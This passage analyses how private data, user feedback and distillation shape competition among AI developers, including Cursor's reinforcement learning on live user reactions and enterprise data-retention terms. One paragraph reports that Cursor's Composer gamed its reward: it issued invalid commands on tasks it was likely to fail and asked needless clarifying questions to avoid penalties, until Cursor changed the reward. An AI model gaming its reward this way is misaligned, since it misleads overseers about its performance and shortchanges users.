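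Card fraud models need private data for both training and use. For every payment, Ant's system spends 50 to 60 milliseconds retrieving the recent history of the customer, the card and the device. When Han and colleagues removed these histories from the model in a test on past data, the share of risky payments it caught fell from 10.1% to 1.8%. A competitor that obtained a copy of Ant's model would therefore gain little without access to the histories.

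Private training data can also reduce the amount of data a new customer has to supply. AlipayHK, a Hong Kong payment service, had only 732 confirmed cases of fraud for training. With a tenth of AlipayHK's labels, a model already trained on Ant's payment histories caught 27.8% of the fraud among the 0.5% of payments it rated riskiest. The same design without that earlier training caught 10.4%, even with all the labels. The results varied a good deal between training runs, but the gap is large. A developer without Ant's histories would probably need many more confirmed cases from AlipayHK to do as well.

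## Coding assistants and company work records

The provider of a coding assistant, an AI program that writes and edits software for a programmer, often finds out within seconds whether a suggestion was any good, because the programmer either keeps it or deletes it. The provider can train its AI on that choice if the programmer's contract allows it. By comparison, Ant usually learns that a payment was fraudulent weeks later, when the cardholder disputes it.

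### What a coding session records

Suppose a programmer at an online shop types "invoices are a cent out when there's a discount" into a coding assistant. The assistant reads four files, rewrites the function that rounds prices, changes a line in the tax table and runs the shop's tests. Two tests fail, so the assistant corrects the function and reruns the tests, which pass. The programmer keeps the new function but undoes the change to the tax table and writes "leave the tax rates alone". A week later the function is still in the shop's code.

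The log of this session contains the request, every step the assistant took, the test results, the edit the programmer kept, and the one the programmer rejected, with the reason. If the shop published its code, outsiders would see only the new function and would not learn that the programmer had rejected a plausible change.

An outsider can reproduce part of the record that a coding assistant collects. A developer can have a model try to repair public code with known faults, then score each attempt by whether automated tests pass. The programmer's reaction is harder to replace because it can reflect requirements that no test covers, such as leaving tax rates unchanged.

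### How Cursor trains on accepted suggestions

Cursor, an American company, makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a prediction by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor trains the model on users' reactions. It reports that Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day in 2025.

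Unwanted suggestions distract people. GitHub's Copilot, an earlier assistant, used a separate small model to score each situation based on 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to train Tab itself to hold back poor suggestions.

Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor can set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

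0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's length and jumps to other parts of the code.

The training program then moves the model's parameters in the direction

average of [R × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, R is the reward and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave to that action. The gradient, ∇, is the change in parameters that would raise the quantity after it fastest. Accepted suggestions therefore become more likely and rejected ones less likely.

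The formula holds only for reactions to the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions from users, which takes one and a half to two hours. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles about 33 million in two hours. A competitor with a hundredth of Cursor's traffic would need more than eight days to handle as many, enough time for Cursor to complete about 100 cycles. The competitor could update on less data, but its updates would be noisier. It would also gain less from buying Cursor's old logs than from having Cursor's users, because those logs record reactions to earlier models.

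The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but users saw far fewer suggestions they did not want. If they had previously accepted 30% of suggestions, for example, rejections would have fallen by about 30%. Jackson and colleagues do not compare this result with training on less data, so it does not show how performance changes with the amount of data.

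The method itself is not a barrier to entry. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open project that copies it with a modified version of a free coding plugin. The plugin records an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass. A university group could run this software, but it would have to find programmers to use it.

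### Training agents on live use

Cursor later applied the same idea to Composer, its model for agents, which carry out whole tasks such as the invoice repair. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated tasks were not enough because a developer can copy the computer an agent works on quite faithfully, but simulating the person who directs the agent is much harder.

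In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are no worse. In a trial that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor measured them on its own product.

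Training on users' live reactions can also teach a model bad habits. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor had to notice both habits and change the reward. A company that only bought the logs could not do this, because it would need new users to test whether a correction worked.

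As agents take on longer tasks, each user will react less often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect each reaction to be more informative, because users will judge a finished piece of work. A developer with few users may then find it practical to pay experts for such judgements, since each one would cover several hours of an agent's work.

Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, instead of training a large language model from scratch. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, close to the 64.8% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a leading closed model at the time. On another benchmark, a task cost $0.44 with Composer 2.5 in its fast mode and $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Data from Cursor's many users explain only part of these results, because Cursor also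 added harder simulated tasks and new training methods.

Elon Musk's xAI has since bought Cursor. MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data*, a post on an investor's blog, relays an argument that Cursor's data could help xAI overtake Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and that Anthropic's Claude Code leads because of a data feedback loop. MBI Deep Dives points out that Claude Code had found its market only in December 2025, and that Codex was already gaining ground. Programmers can easily switch assistants, so a better product may attract users quickly, but a leader can also lose them easily. The loop also depends on use improving the assistant, and nobody has published a measurement of how much a given increase in use does so.

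### Work data that AI companies buy

AI developers get some work data under the terms of consumer accounts. A 2025 review of six developers' privacy policies found that all six appeared to train on chats by default. In August 2025 Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. An employee who uses a personal account at work may therefore give a developer material that the employer's own contract would have protected.

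Companies such as Mercor and Surge recruit lawyers, consultants and other specialists to write example answers, grading guides and explanations of their reasoning. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) describes advertisements for people to turn old files into polished Word documents and to write realistic investigations of companies for sale. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, estimates that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. A model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, and the training program reinforces the attempts that pass.

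Will Depue, a former OpenAI engineer, estimates that data vendors sell about $7 billion of data a year, not counting what AI companies spend collecting their own. He expects the total to exceed $100 billion by 2030. A model's last few errors take the most data to remove. Depue argues that removing them is also worth the most, because a program that does 99% of a job still needs an employee beside it. If he is right, demand for data could grow even as each new batch improves the model less.

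AI companies also acquire work that people have already done. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real documents and code from past jobs, with confidential details removed, so it could compare its agents' work with people's. These files may belong to a former employer, which has not agreed to the sale. A failed company's records can also be sold. MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* mentions that Alphabet bid for Spirit Airlines' data in a bankruptcy auction. Depue suggests that AI companies could buy whole businesses for their data, or run some at a loss to collect more.

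A developer can collect data on ordinary office tasks by recording people as they use the software. The recording pairs images of the screen with each click and keystroke, so it captures the steps that turn an empty spreadsheet into a finished one. Mind2Web, a public collection from 2023, contains more than 2,000 tasks on 137 websites. A competitor can also pay for recordings of its own.

Records of a particular company's work and its consequences, such as ten years of an insurer's claims and the disputes that followed, are harder to buy. An expert can invent a realistic claim but can only guess how it would have turned out. An AI company needs the insurer's permission to get such records.

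### What business contracts forbid

Insurers and banks often use the same AI models as consumers, but under stricter terms. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it does not train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has never trained on such data without explicit permission and never will.

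Some customers also negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed a request. This goes further than a ban on training, which only restricts what the provider may do with a document, because no stored copy remains for an employee to read, a thief to steal, or the provider to use if its policy changes.

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for at least 30 days when customers used its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and also covered customers who used the models through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic's reason was that some serious misuse becomes visible only across many sessions and accounts, as when an attacker splits a cyberattack into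 requests that each look harmless.

OpenAI responded in August with a preview of a system that looks for such patterns without giving OpenAI staff access to the content. The customer stores the content or holds the encryption key, and OpenAI receives only a warning giving the activity's type and severity. Anthropic then announced a similar system, in which the customer can keep the data in its own cloud account and warnings go to the customer's staff.

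The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default for the newest version, Fable 5.2. Eligible customers could have zero retention temporarily while they waited for the new system. OpenAI's promise is also conditional, since OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

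### Claims that providers absorb know-how

In September 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that the three companies had demanded new guarantees or were reducing their use of some models. They feared that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their intellectual property, though the restrictions are not evidence that either provider does so. According to 黃 (2026), in *輝達對Anthropic踩煞車！限制Claude碰敏感業務 Palantir、國防巨頭也出手*, Nvidia still allowed Claude Fable for less sensitive work such as open-source software, but used its own Nemotron models to monitor its supply chain.

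Several people have made the stronger claim that providers are already absorbing their customers' knowledge. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that companies "pay for intelligence twice", once in money and once in the knowledge they reveal. Alex Karp of Palantir gave a similar warning. Forlini (2026) reports both statements and the providers' denials in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*. Microsoft sells its own AI services, Palantir sells software that manages companies' data, and Nvidia sells the chips on which companies can run their own models. All three could gain if customers moved sensitive work away from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two providers also have an obvious interest in denying the claim.

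*Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore* (Chavez, 2026) offers more specific evidence. Tom Chavez co-founded a company that sells privacy software, so he too has something to gain. He argues that AI providers learn from their business customers even if their models don't. OpenAI's contract lets it use de-identified, combined data to improve its services. The company has published a study of 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations, sorted by task and job title and matched with the organisations' financial results.

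OpenAI could learn from such a study that finance departments use its product mainly to reconcile invoices, and that the heaviest users are growing fast. It might then build an invoicing product that competes with its customers' software. It would not learn the rounding rule in the online shop's code. Providers also collect metadata (facts about use rather than content). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that neither company trains models on metadata. The harm Chavez describes is thus a loss of commercial secrecy, which a ban on training does not prevent.

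His other example is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had a key result by August 2026, after working with tools that included Codex. Rumours of a breakthrough spread, and OpenAI put about 10,000 AI agents to work on the problem. It announced a solution on 8 September, a day after Buckmaster posted his results. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that de-identified usage data from the two mathematicians had helped improve its models. Two days later it said an internal review had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts.

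If OpenAI's account is right, a rumour was enough, and no retention policy would have stopped it. Outsiders cannot check that account, because only OpenAI can inspect its training data and logs. Business customers have the same problem, so they have to rely on contracts, audits and the provider's fear of losing their business.

Some companies therefore run open-weight models on their own machines, though Forlini notes that this takes more expertise and may mean weaker performance. Neither the closed provider nor the developer of the open model then receives the data. A commenter on Depue's essay proposed models that learn while in use inside a customer's own systems and send nothing back. Cursor is exploring a version of Composer that adapts to a particular organisation. Such learning would tie the customer to its supplier, as with the surgeon's dictation program.

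### Distillation and the price of copying

A provider can keep its training data secret, but it cannot sell a model's work without showing that work to the buyer. That work can then be used to train another model, which is called distillation. Distillation makes the value of the data less excludable, even when the data stay secret.

Suppose a provider pays experts $500 each for 100,000 worked examples, a total of $50 million, and the model trained on them can produce a comparable example for $1. A competitor could then buy 100,000 examples for $100,000, a five-hundredth of the original cost, though they would include the model's mistakes. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a provider may hesitate to pay for data that rivals can copy: it would have to recover most of its $50 million in the months before copies appear. Abbott similarly feared that compulsory sharing would discourage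 collection.

Patel thinks this explains why outsiders stay close behind the leaders. In his view, data drive most of the progress in AI, and anyone can distil them through the public interfaces that providers sell. Training tricks and details of a model's design are much harder to infer from its outputs. If these tricks and details were the main source of progress, he argues, competitors would take longer to catch up.

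His conclusion does not follow from the short lag alone, because methods spread in other ways. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and Chinese developers describe many of their designs openly. Developers also train on much the same public web data. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, gives more weight to methods. MBI Deep Dives quotes him as saying that a developer with only the computing power used to train GPT-3 could now produce a model somewhat better than GPT-4. He attributes most of the improvement in general training data to better filtering of the web, which needs computing power and tedious work but no private records.

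Patel does have a good answer to the idea that an outsider could make up for missing data with a larger model. The two-term error formula from the section on driverless cars also fits language models. In the Chinchilla study of 2022, the exponent α for model size was about 0.34 and the exponent β for data about 0.28. When a developer makes the best use of its computing budget, the error due to model size is β/α, or 0.82, times the error due to limited data. An infinitely large model would have none of the first error, so the second could grow by a factor of 1.82 without making the total worse. The developer could then manage with

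1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. An outsider with a fiftieth of the leader's data could not close the gap this way, unless it also found a better method.

Providers have recently made distillation harder. When a request appears to be for distillation, Fable 5 passes it to an older model, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days*. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes action by three US security agencies, new complaints from Anthropic, and OpenAI's first public report on its countermeasures. Chinese developers released little of note for two months afterwards, and some observers concluded that these developers had depended on copying.

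Moonshot then announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth in the world. 佘 calls this a counterexample to the view that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. Moonshot credits new designs for the progress of the previous version, K3. The release shows that the new limits did not stop a strong competitor, but not how much distillation had contributed, since a developer could have collected outputs before the limits tightened or found ways round them.

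### How far open-weight models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the days since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points on a broad index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The result depends on the date of measurement because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

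The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives figures for general ability, cybersecurity and a test with questions about photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

| What the comparison covers | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Broad index, best open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
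| Broad index, best American open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The gap between open-weight and frontier models seems to have narrowed in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

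The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that open-weight developers prepare especially well for tests they can see. All the figures leave out models that closed companies have trained but not released. Even so, a lag of three to ten months is short compared with the 17 years Bing would need to match 13 months of Google's clicks. Depue nevertheless expects data to become a major competitive advantage, and companies' models to diverge as they train on more exclusive data. He cites OpenAI's strength in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity as early signs, though each company may also have put more research and computing power into its speciality.

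These tests measure little of what a coding assistant learns from its users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust than their scores suggest, especially for people who bring new problems every day. It names work with agents as the first clear area where closed companies could pull ahead, possibly by training directly on users' feedback. It also predicts that restrictions on distillation will not determine the balance between open and closed models, because distillation helps but is "not a panacea".

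### What outputs reveal

A competitor can ask a coding assistant to repair an invoice function and see the repair. If it trains its own model on many such answers, the model can learn how the assistant writes code, what it checks first and how it explains a change. The model can also learn some of what users taught the assistant. If thousands of programmers have undone the assistant's edits to tax tables, the assistant will rarely suggest such edits, and a model trained on its answers will probably avoid them too.

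The competitor can't see the reactions behind that habit, including which alternatives users rejected and whether an accepted edit caused trouble a month later. It also has to think of the questions itself, and may never ask about discounts and tax tables together, while the provider sees what users ask for every day.

The outputs also do not normally contain a customer's records, and they cannot reveal them from training if the provider kept its promise not to train on them. The customer's code enters the model only when the customer uses it, like the current prices that Bloomberg supplies to a trader. Any assistant can read that code if the customer allows it.

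Distillation copies what a provider has learned up to a certain day, but Cursor can release a new version of its agent five hours later, based on user reactions that no competitor has seen. A competitor needs its own users to learn from such reactions. Cursor gained its users largely by offering other companies' models in a good editor, before it had a strong model of its own. A newcomer can do the same with an open-weight model that is a few months behind, if programmers like its product enough to accept a weaker model.
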